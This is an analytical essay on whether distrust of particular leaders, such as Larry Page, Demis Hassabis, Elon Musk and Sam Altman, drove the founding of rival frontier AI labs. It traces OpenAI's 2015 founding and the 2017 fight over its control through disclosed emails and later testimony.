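# Distrust of Individual Leaders as a Cause of Competition Between Frontier AI Labs

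## What counts as distrust of a person, and how to tell whether it caused anything

Frontier labs train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Several began, by their founders' own account, because the founders did not want a particular person to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Whoever builds AGI first might hold unusual power, so the character of a lab's leader seems to matter more than that of, say, the head of a car company. The blogger Nielsen jokes about this pattern in *How AI Labs Proliferate*: there are 14 competing labs, someone announces that nobody can trust these people with superintelligence, and soon there are 15.

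Whether the joke is accurate matters in practice. If distrust of particular people creates labs, and more labs speed up the race, then replacing a leader might slow it, and so might rules that bind whoever leads. If the labs came from money and opportunity, a new leader would change little, because someone else would start the next lab anyway. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opened by suggesting that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the rivalry between those two companies. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so claims like this need to be made carefully.

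### The labs and the people

| Founded | Lab | Main founders |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind (Google bought it in 2014) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff |
| 2023 | xAI | Elon Musk and a team of researchers |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders |
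| 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati and other former OpenAI staff |

- Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, runs Google DeepMind.
- Larry Page co-founded Google and was its chief executive when it bought DeepMind.
- Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator before becoming OpenAI's chief executive.
- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was OpenAI's main early donor and left its board in 2018.
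- Greg Brockman came to OpenAI from the payments company Stripe and became its president.
- Ilya Sutskever left Google's research staff to join OpenAI, where he was chief scientist until 2024.
- Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until December 2020 and is Anthropic's chief executive.
- Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024.

Four of the five labs after DeepMind had founders who came from OpenAI. We would expect this whether OpenAI's leaders drove people away or OpenAI employed the people investors most wanted to fund, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether its leaders were the cause.

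### Distrust of a person and distrust of an institution

Person-level distrust is the belief that a named individual is dishonest, reckless, power-seeking or badly motivated, and so should not control advanced AI. Institution-level distrust is the belief that an organisation would act badly whoever led it, because of its owners, incentives or rules. Some research supports this distinction. Wiglaf Journal's *Trust and Business Relationships* reports that Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone found, in dealings between vendors and customers, that trust in a person is distinct from trust between organisations.

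In practice, people mix distrust of a company with distrust of the person who leads it. Altman wrote in 2015 that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop AGI first, while Musk, by Brockman and Sutskever's account, feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Both remarks come from emails disclosed through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and collected in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Later accounts tend to mention only the company or only the person. Fortune (2023) presented OpenAI as a nonprofit meant to be everything DeepMind and Google were not. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2025 that OpenAI's founders did not trust Hassabis with so much power. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, which reported his claim, included no reply from Hassabis.

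A rough test of whether such remarks express distrust of the leader is to ask whether the worry would remain if the leader left. Sometimes it would, even if it began with that person's conduct. The management scholar Sim Sitkin observes in Duke Fuqua's *Why Institutional Trust Breaks Down and How to Rebuild It* that people often forgive single lapses but take contradictions more seriously when they seem to run through an organisation's policies, leadership decisions or culture.

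Person-level distrust also bundles together four beliefs: that a leader lies, has poor judgement, wants power, or holds the wrong values. These come apart easily. A scrupulously honest person can have terrible judgement, and a zealot may be quite candid about aims that horrify everyone else. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in a standard model of trust inside organisations, name three things that people look for in someone they might trust:

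- Ability is skill within a specific domain. One could trust a leader to raise money and not to decide when a model is safe to release. Poor judgement is a failure here.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Power-seeking fits here, though loosely, since the fear about AGI concerns everybody and not one colleague.
- Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Lying and wrong values both count against it.

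Mayer and colleagues do not separate the last two, because only the perceived level of integrity matters in their model. For AI labs, combining them hides too much.

Real complaints mix these beliefs. On September 20, 2017, during talks about who should run OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever sent Altman and Musk an email that contains three of the four. They wrote that they had not been able to "fully trust" Altman's judgements and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They told Musk he had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you", despite saying that he did not want to control AGI. Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and told them to go off on their own or carry on with OpenAI as a nonprofit. According to a note by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, Altman admitted that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever during the talks.

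Separating the beliefs matters because they call for different remedies. Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, argue that formal rules and contracts can address doubts about whether someone will perform reliably, but not doubts about their values. If that carries over, an outside audit could reassure people who think a leader is careless, but not people who think the leader wants the wrong future. Rules may even backfire. *Trust and Collaboration in the Aftermath of Conflict*, a study of firms in dispute, found that contract terms meant to control a partner raised trust in the partner's competence, lowered trust in its goodwill, and on balance made further collaboration less likely. Supplier contracts are very different from AGI development, so this evidence is only a caution.

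### The causal test

*Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017) finds that researchers use "distrust" for both a belief and behaviour such as heavier monitoring or looking for a failsafe. Founding a rival lab would be an extreme case of the behaviour. But the belief often doesn't lead to such behaviour. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they distrust when outside controls punish deceit, when little is at stake, or when the other person's motives happen to fit what they want. Brockman and Sutskever, for example, kept working with Altman for years after 2017. An angry email therefore shows that its writer distrusted someone, but not what the distrust caused.

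The test for each case is this: would this person have left, founded or hurried if someone else had led the same organisation?

In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), the political scientist Jack Levy recommends starting from a small, easily imagined change, predicting only a short way ahead, checking whether other people's reactions would have returned history to its original course, and comparing the result with competing counterfactuals. For AI labs, the first rule means that the substitute leader has to be someone who could really have had the job, because almost anyone would have stayed to work for a perfectly trustworthy leader. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* (2017) describes the same exercise with American presidents, replacing each with their most plausible contender. It concludes that Theodore Roosevelt mostly affected the timing of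 events, while economic growth and geography had more influence.

Distrust likely affected the timing of new AI labs, too. If a founder would have stayed under another leader, distrust was necessary for the new lab to exist. If the founder would have left anyway two years later, distrust determined when the lab began. This second effect is weaker but still matters in a race, and The Strategist's essay notes that fairly small choices early on can lead to large differences later.

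One weakness of the test is that it assumes the organisation would have been the same under a different chief executive. A chief executive signs the deals, recruits the board and shapes the rules, so a different one might have built a different organisation. The best fix is to ask how the person who left would have reacted if somebody else had made the same decisions. A researcher who quits after a commercial deal is objecting to the institution or its policy if they would have found the deal intolerable from any chief executive. They are objecting to the person if they found it intolerable because this chief executive had promised something different.

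Someone who distrusts the boss and also wants to run a lab may have two reasons to leave, each sufficient on its own. The person would still leave if either reason were removed, so a test that counts only necessary reasons as causes would rule out both. In that case, it makes sense to say that distrust contributed to the departure but wasn't necessary for it.

Competition can also cause distrust. Guo and colleagues sort the sources of distrust into the temperament of the person who distrusts, the conduct of the person distrusted, and the situation. The situational causes in their review include competition between groups and competition for rewards. Both fit the AI industry fairly well, so rivals there may distrust each other because they compete. Distrust recorded before a split is therefore stronger evidence that it caused the competition than distrust first voiced once the two companies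 are competing for customers.

### Rival explanations

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation to distrust. People who move for money should move when the offer elsewhere is better, whoever is in charge. Employers evidently believed this motive mattered. When OpenAI was starting, Altman told his colleagues that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone in the new lab. Commercial opportunity is a related explanation, but it concerns investors more than salaries. If it is the main cause, foundings should cluster when capital is plentiful, and people should also leave companies whose leaders are well liked.

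Motives of credit and status are harder to tell from distrust, because someone overlooked by a boss has a new reason to think badly of the boss. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises reporting by Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, on the split that produced Anthropic. Hagey found plenty of evidence for the official account, that Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. Hagey also found personal slights, power struggles and a constant feeling of being overlooked, especially between Brockman and Dario Amodei.

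A lab founded over a technical disagreement should pursue research that the old lab refused to do. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a digest of Kevin Roose's book on the leaders of the three big labs, describes Hassabis as doubting the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add computing power and data. Altman and Amodei both bet on them. A dispute about scaling could therefore help explain why OpenAI and DeepMind diverged, but it can hardly explain why Amodei left Altman.

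The remaining motive, the wish to lead, is probably the hardest to rule out, because every founder of a lab ends up with a good deal of power over it. It is easiest to test for in cases where a third person could have taken charge. Someone who objects only to one leader should accept a trustworthy substitute, so rejecting one suggests that they want the job themselves.

### How far to believe the evidence

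Contemporaneous evidence, meaning emails, memos and notes that people wrote while the decision was still open, comes first. The writers did not know how things would end, which protects these documents from hindsight bias. Levy describes this bias as the tendency to think an outcome was likelier all along after learning that it happened. But people also write emails to get something. Brockman and Sutskever were bargaining over control of OpenAI when they questioned Altman and Musk, so their message was a negotiating move as well as an expression of doubt. A lawsuit adds a further slant because each side picks the exhibits that help its case, and the public sees the worst lines of a long correspondence and few of the dull, friendly ones. Zilis's note, for example, is both early and partisan.

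Sworn testimony ranks second. A witness who lies risks prosecution, and the opposing lawyer can produce an old email that contradicts the story. But witnesses testify years after the events, usually with money or reputation at stake and after preparation by their own lawyers. They also answer only questions relevant to the legal claims, which may include whether a leader broke a promise to a donor but rarely include whether an employee would have stayed under a different chief executive.

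On-the-record recollections, in interviews and podcasts, come third. They at least have a named source, but founders have an interest in a flattering origin story, since "we could not trust him" attracts idealistic recruits better than "we wanted our own company". Nielsen calls being "the responsible ones" each lab's founding mythology, and Levy calls the general habit "counterfactuals of convenience". The leaders they left have an interest in attributing the departure to ambition or pique, so their accounts deserve the same suspicion. Anyone's memory can also be unreliable. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* discusses an investigation in which many people around Altman said that he lies habitually. Altman spoke to the reporters on the record several times and, by the blog's account, could not remember much about the accusations. Forgetting is convenient for an accused person,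 but it is also common after several years, so it neither confirms nor rebuts the accusations.

Reporting from unnamed sources ranks last because readers cannot weigh the motives of people they cannot identify, and ten sources from one camp may share a single point of view. The Strategist's essay adds that journalists dwell on leaders' personalities because it makes good copy, while social scientists make the opposite mistake of treating history as inevitable. Good reporting can still be very useful, particularly where it reproduces documents. According to 龙's summary, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Roose interviewed more than 150 people for an *Atlantic* article on the OpenAI–Anthropic split, and the article mixes their accounts with an email that Amodei wrote in December 2017. The documents and interviews in such an article belong at different ranks. In the passages the summary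 quotes, Amodei attacks a fund-raising plan in the email, while the harshest judgements of character come from the interviews.

Summaries of such reporting are even weaker evidence. In his column, VandeHei portrays Amodei as believing he must build the technology before "the reckless" do, then adds that it is unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman. Only the second reading would make distrust of a person the cause.

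## The founding of OpenAI, 2015: fear of Larry Page and Demis Hassabis

OpenAI's founders did not want Google to build AGI first, but here too it is often hard to tell whether they feared the company, its head, Larry Page, or Demis Hassabis, who ran its lab DeepMind. They did at least discuss their fears in emails that Musk's lawsuit later made public.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

Musk invested in DeepMind before he competed with it. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which Time excerpted in 2023, Hassabis convinced Musk that AI might be dangerous, and Musk put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor it. A few weeks later he described the company to Page, an old friend whose house he often stayed at. Musk kept raising the dangers of AI in their late-night conversations, and Isaacson writes that Page was dismissive.

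When Google set out to buy DeepMind, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said, according to Isaacson's book (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Business Insider's summary of the book says Musk also tried to buy DeepMind himself because he distrusted Page and Page's views on AI. Google bought the company in 2014, for $500 million according to Fortune.

Musk's remark to Hassabis is a very clear statement of distrust of an individual, since he named Page and not Google. But it comes from a biographer who spent three years following Musk and published nine years after the sale. Musk also wanted to buy DeepMind himself, which is equally consistent with fearing Page and with wanting to lead the field. He apparently had no objection to Hassabis at this point, since Hassabis ran the company he wanted to buy.

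### The quarrel with Page

Musk and Page had their best-known argument at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley, but accounts differ on which one. Isaacson dates it to 2013, before the sale of DeepMind. The New York Times article *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens with Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015 and places the argument there. Musk also dated the conversation to 2015 in court, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026).

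The accounts agree that Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. They differ on what else Page said:

- In the Times version, which Business Insider (2023) summarises, Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines.
- In Isaacson's version, as DP Tribune reports it, he asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence.
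- In Musk's testimony, which Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) quotes, he said that AI wiping out all humans would be fine so long as the AI survived.

The last of these is by far the most damning, and it comes from Musk's sworn testimony in a lawsuit he brought. Neither Roytburg nor Aaj News includes a reply from Page. The closest thing to his side is the question in Isaacson's book, which sounds more like a philosophical challenge than a plan. Fortune also quotes Page at a TED event calling Musk's aim of going to Mars "to back up humanity" a worthy goal, which suggests that Page did care whether humanity survived.

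The date of the quarrel affects what it could have caused. An argument in 2013 could explain why Musk tried to stop the sale, but would leave a gap of about two years before OpenAI's founding. An argument in July 2015 came too late to start the project, because Altman had proposed the lab in May and Musk had accepted an outline of it in June, but it could still have made Musk more eager to fund it. Musk and Page evidently had this argument more than once, so both dates may be right.

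It is also unclear whether the quarrel ended Musk's friendship with Page. Business Insider's 2023 summary suggests that it did, but Musk said in a sworn deposition in September 2025 that the break came when he recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reports that he recalled Page, fellow Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis doing "everything they could" to keep Sutskever, and that he said Page never spoke to him again. If so, the competition caused the personal breach rather than resulting from it.

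### What the founders wrote at the time

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and hire many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-like rewards if the project succeeded. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation."

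Altman's reason would apply no matter who ran Google, so it reflects distrust of the institution. It is also rather thin, because he didn't explain what Google would do wrong.

On June 24 Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". When it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman thought that whoever ran the team probably should not sit on that board. Musk answered, "Agree on all." The plan would have stopped any one person from controlling the technology, but Altman and Musk evidently saw less of a problem with a small group deciding the future of AI if they were both in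 it.

Musk also worried about OpenAI's own governance, though he objected to its structure rather than to Altman's character. In October he told Altman that governance was "critical", because he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction. In November he objected that the lab sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and that paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives.

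Later that month, Musk proposed calling the lab "Freemind", the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Digital Today interprets the name as a protest against one company monopolising AI. Musk was still undecided about "Freemind" in an exchange with Brockman reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). He also liked "Freeman", which reminded him of the hero of the video game *Half-Life* and suggested the lab's aim, "maximum freedom of action for humanity".

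The table sets these messages beside some later ones.

| Date | Writer | Object of the fear | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2015 | Altman | Google | "someone other than Google" |
| November 22, 2015 | Brockman | No named rival | wanted to enter the field "as a neutral group" |
| November 2015 | Musk | DeepMind | "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" |
| February 22, 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | "one mind to rule the world philosophy" |
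| April 27, 2016 | Musk | Concentrated power in general | "any one company or person" |
| September 20, 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | Hassabis | "Demis could create an AGI dictatorship" |
| December 2018 | Musk | Hassabis | "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis" |

None of the 2015 messages in the table names Page or Hassabis. Brockman and Sutskever, not Musk, chose the word "dictatorship", and they added that they shared the fear. They wrote this nearly two years after the founding, during the dispute over control of OpenAI.

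Musk's phrases from 2015 and 2016 don't necessarily refer to a person. In Tolkien's story the ring corrupts almost anyone who holds it, so the comparison is more a criticism of concentrated power than of Hassabis. "One mind" could mean Hassabis or a single all-powerful machine. Three days before using the phrase, Musk had estimated the chance of "DeepMind creating a deep mind", where the mind is clearly an AI. PC Gamer's writer, who reads the emails as attributing the "one mind" philosophy to Hassabis, still asks whether the real worry was his trustworthiness or Google's ownership of AGI.

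The best evidence that Musk distrusted Hassabis personally in 2015 comes from Brockman. He testified in May 2026 that at an early dinner about AI, the first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" He also called Musk "fixated" on Hassabis, according to The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. Brockman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, and describing Musk this way suited his side. Still, his account fits a 2016 message in which Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming". In that message, though, Musk seems alarmed mainly by how far ahead DeepMind was. He compared its position to playing in the Super Bowl while OpenAI played in the Puppy Bowl.

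Hassabis came closest to replying at the time in a friendly email to Musk on January 2, 2016, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). He wished Musk's family a happy new year and congratulated him on landing a rocket. He then objected to OpenAI's promise to open-source its work, which he called "actually very dangerous" and no panacea. He didn't address any suspicion about his motives, and may not have known of it.

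Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." Within a month of the launch, the founders had privately accepted a good part of Hassabis's objection. This makes it hard to attribute OpenAI's founding to a deep disagreement about openness.

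### Musk's testimony eleven years later

On April 28, 2026, Musk told a jury in Oakland that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft while running a competing lab, xAI. He claimed that OpenAI had abandoned a charitable mission, so it helped his case to describe the founding as a moral response to a man who didn't care whether humans survived. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers, who had the opposite interest, argued that Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it. Musk answered that he could have started it as a for-profit and "specifically chose not to".

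Isaacson's book described the quarrel in September 2023, before Musk first sued in 2024, so he did not invent the story for the trial. But the emails contradict the claim that OpenAI exists because of the insult. Altman made the written proposal, and the reason he gave had nothing to do with Page. Musk also testified that he came up with "the idea, the name" and recruited the key people. There is some support for his claim about the name, since Internal Tech Emails lists a message of December 3, 2015 in which he suggests "Open AI Institute". His claim about the idea is hard to reconcile with Altman's email of May 25.

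The judge said that the trial, like many, came down to whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But the emails predate the dispute, so this point does not depend on choosing between Musk and Altman as witnesses. Musk's testimony is decent evidence that Page's attitude frightened him, but poor evidence that OpenAI would not have existed without the insult.

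### Would they have founded it anyway?

Altman's email would have read the same if somebody else had run Google in 2015. Google's lead was reason enough to want a competitor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in his deposition that Google was the dominant player in machine learning around then, and said that Microsoft tracked DeepMind because of its breakthroughs. The founders kept worrying about Google and DeepMind after Sundar Pichai replaced Page as Google's chief executive that autumn. This is only weak evidence that the worry wasn't about Page himself, because Page had moved up to the parent company, Alphabet, and was now Pichai's boss.

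Musk's motives are harder to judge. A sceptic would say that he was going to find a reason to lead an AI lab with or without Page, and could cite his attempt to buy DeepMind and his later demand for control of OpenAI. The person he feared also changed. In 2013 or 2014, he thought Page should not control AI and was asking Hassabis to stay independent, but by 2018 he saw Hassabis as the danger. If Musk distrusts whoever is leading in AI, he may be objecting to being behind rather than to the particular person.

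An innocent explanation for the shift is that Hassabis sold to Page against Musk's advice, and Musk may reasonably have thought less of him for it. Musk's conduct in 2015 also counts against the sceptic. He accepted a plan in which he would hold one of five votes and someone else would run the team. He became co-chair with Altman and does not seem to have asked to be chief executive. If he had simply wanted his own lab, he could have paid for one outright.

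Distrust of Page therefore probably contributed to Musk's decision to fund OpenAI, though it seems quite possible that a smaller OpenAI would have existed without him. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million before Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment, so as not to sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. By OpenAI's own account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Without Musk, recruiting Sutskever might have been harder, since Musk says he persuaded him to join, and some of the other donors may have given because Musk was involved.

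### The first hiring contest

The researchers who joined had their own reasons, and the founders wrote very little about Page or Hassabis in their emails about hiring. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, so the ideals in it also served to recruit. In his draft, he warned that the pay would be low compared with other offers but said that the goal and the structure were right.

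On December 11, the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned that he had just heard DeepMind would make counteroffers to the recruits the next day to try to kill the new lab. He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference. Altman thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission", but he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year to show that OpenAI would look after them. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes and offered to phone anyone who was wavering.

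According to an email Brockman sent the following February, the founding team had initially received offers of $175,000 each. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000, or 57%, and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. OpenAI was responding to a rumour that Altman had passed on, and the emails don't show what DeepMind actually offered or to how many people. The one DeepMind offer in Brockman's list is for $250,000 a year, which is less than OpenAI's new salary of $275,000.

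Other companies were offering far more. Brockman's list includes a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab, and a Google researcher who earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. OpenAI added a small stake in Y Combinator to its salaries, but some of its recruits probably still gave up a lot of money, so pay alone doesn't explain why they came. Sutskever acknowledged that openness attracted researchers, and the chance to work with him presumably did too. According to Altman, the recruits were joking that DeepMind's offers lacked "do the right thing" on their side. This suggests they thought OpenAI had the better cause, but it doesn't show that they distrusted Hassabis.

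Any well-funded lab recruiting from the same 50 people would have pushed up salaries, whatever its founders thought of Page, but fear of DeepMind made Musk push them higher. When Brockman asked in February 2016 whether to keep pay where it was, Musk answered, "Let's go higher." He wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The same email contains the line about one mind ruling the world, so here, at least, a document from the time connects a fear about who would control AI to a decision to spend more.

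Musk also wanted OpenAI to move quickly. Three days earlier he had told the team that it needed a significant result within six to nine months, and that overestimating competitors was far better than underestimating them. That month Altman warned him that the lab would need more money than planned, because of salaries in the field and "the speed at which you want to grow". Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years.

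By December 2016, a year after OpenAI was founded, Musk was worried that it would not be enough to counter DeepMind. He told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people at OpenAI felt less urgency. The founders had chosen the nonprofit form so that the technology would belong to everyone, but Musk now saw it as a handicap in the race with DeepMind.

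## Elon Musk and OpenAI: the 2017 fight over control, xAI and the 2026 trial

By the summer of 2017, Musk was no longer the only one at OpenAI who doubted that a nonprofit could keep up with DeepMind. That July, Sutskever sent him and Brockman an email titled "The business of building AGI", arguing that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only lacked modern hardware. He wrote that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers struggle to keep a slower experiment in their heads. He concluded that how much a lab could discover depended on how much computing it could do in about a week. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, had around 100,000 graphics chips, and he wrote that OpenAI would eventually need "large amounts of capital".

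The next day, Brockman texted Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later, Musk sent them an article about Beijing's plans for AI, commenting that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course.

The founders wanted a for-profit company because computing was expensive, not because of anyone's character. They came into conflict when they had to decide who would own and run it.

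### What each founder asked for

Zilis talked to Brockman and Sutskever on the last weekend of August and sent Musk a list of seven questions they had not resolved. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They were otherwise fairly flexible. By Zilis's account, they could accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but not if he wanted more control while spending less time. Musk answered seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

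The talks continued anyway. The table shows roughly where each founder stood by mid-September, according to the emails and texts that Musk's lawsuit later made public.

| Founder | Share of the company | Board seats under Musk's plan | Title wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 50–60% | Four of the first seven | Chief executive |
| Altman | Unclear | One | Chief executive |
| Brockman | At first an equal split, later a little over a tenth of Musk's share | One | None mentioned |
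| Sutskever | A little over a tenth of Musk's share | One | None mentioned |

Musk described his plan for the board on September 13. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone they invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose", which does not sound much like someone seeking dictatorial control.

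But Musk also wanted every new director to need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, six would have to agree, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked any newcomer and kept his majority for as long as he liked, despite his promise to give up control. Musk evidently didn't see this as a problem. He wrote that boards of good, smart people almost never fight a battle that comes down to a single vote.

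### The email of September 20

A week later, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman to say they had nearly made a mistake by committing to the deal without raising several worries. They had kept quiet because they were afraid of losing both men as partners. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which has the subject line "Honest Thoughts".

They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but he had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They concluded that he might well keep control when the time came, "despite current intent to the contrary".

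Musk had apparently reassured them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it. Threatening to leave would not give them power if the company no longer needed them.

Everyone involved accepted that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and Musk feared that Hassabis could create one. Brockman and Sutskever's main argument was that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". This assumes that AGI could give its controller enormous power, that nobody can guarantee what someone will want years later, and that a safer structure was available. If all three hold, the conclusion applies equally to Hassabis, Musk, Altman or anyone else, however good their character. The third assumption is the weakest, since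 they said they could create such a structure but did not describe it.

This was mostly institution-level distrust. They would have objected to anyone who asked for Musk's terms, although his behaviour in the negotiations made the danger seem more real to them. They also had a smaller institutional worry that Tesla's duty to its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission if OpenAI bought the chip start-up Cerebras through Tesla, as they expected.

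Their doubts about Altman were more personal. They wrote that they didn't understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what a system is designed to minimise, and so didn't know what he was after. They couldn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They also asked how AGI connected to his political goals. They thought they knew what Musk wanted and feared where it would lead. A different board could have helped with that, but it is much harder to write rules against a motive nobody can identify.

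The email also praised Altman. Brockman and Sutskever called him "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk and admitted that he had stood his ground on long-term control when they were ready to ignore the question. At the trial in 2026, Altman testified that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The email supports his account insofar as he did resist Musk's control in 2017, but it doesn't show whether he did so on principle or because he wanted the job himself.

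Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the issue of control, and that they had not spoken their "full truth" in the negotiation. People seldom admit such things when bargaining, which makes the rest of the email more believable.

### The replies

Musk replied nine minutes after Brockman and Sutskever sent the email. He called it the final straw and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Within the hour he added that the earlier offer no longer stood. He didn't respond to the argument about dictatorship. He worried that they would use his donations and then leave, so by this point the distrust was mutual.

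Altman wrote the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Privately, he had doubts about his colleagues. Zilis reported to Musk that Altman had lost trust in Brockman and Sutskever and found their messages inconsistent and at times childish. He had told them he needed ten days away to work out how far he could trust them and how much he wanted to work with them. He was also bothered that they kept the whole team informed about the talks, which he felt was a distraction.

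The two colleagues had just admitted to hiding their doubts from him during a crucial negotiation, and most people would need time to get over that, though one could also see his reaction as punishing them for asking fair questions. Zilis's note is a second-hand summary written for Musk, so it probably shouldn't carry much weight either way.

The distrust prevented a deal but did not lead to a new lab. Brockman and Sutskever agreed to continue with the nonprofit, and nobody left that autumn.

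### Musk's departure in 2018

The founders still had no way to pay for the computers. They considered an initial coin offering, which would have raised money by selling cryptocurrency tokens, but some of the safety team had concerns. Musk ruled it out on January 31, 2018, saying OpenAI would lose its credibility.

He wrote that email after Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at Tesla, sent him figures from a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83 papers, and the strongest universities 20 to 30 each. Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only solutions he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps of both. He said that either things would improve and he would become much more involved, or he would cut his involvement to "near zero" and publicly distance himself. He said he had a lot of respect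 for his colleagues' abilities but wasn't happy with how they had managed things.

Brockman replied that he wanted a major expansion of OpenAI itself, and that its "biggest tool" was the moral high ground. Karpathy told Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not seriously compete with a company worth $800 billion. He thought becoming a for-profit might attract investment, but building a product would distract from research. The most promising option, he thought, was for OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, writing that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that no other path "could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

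OpenAI did not join Tesla, and Musk left the board that February. OpenAI said publicly that his departure would avoid a future conflict of interest, because Tesla was doing more AI work. This explanation was true but incomplete. In late March, Zilis reminded him to send a formal resignation, and in the same email she described a possible announcement presenting Tesla as a "full-stack AI lab".

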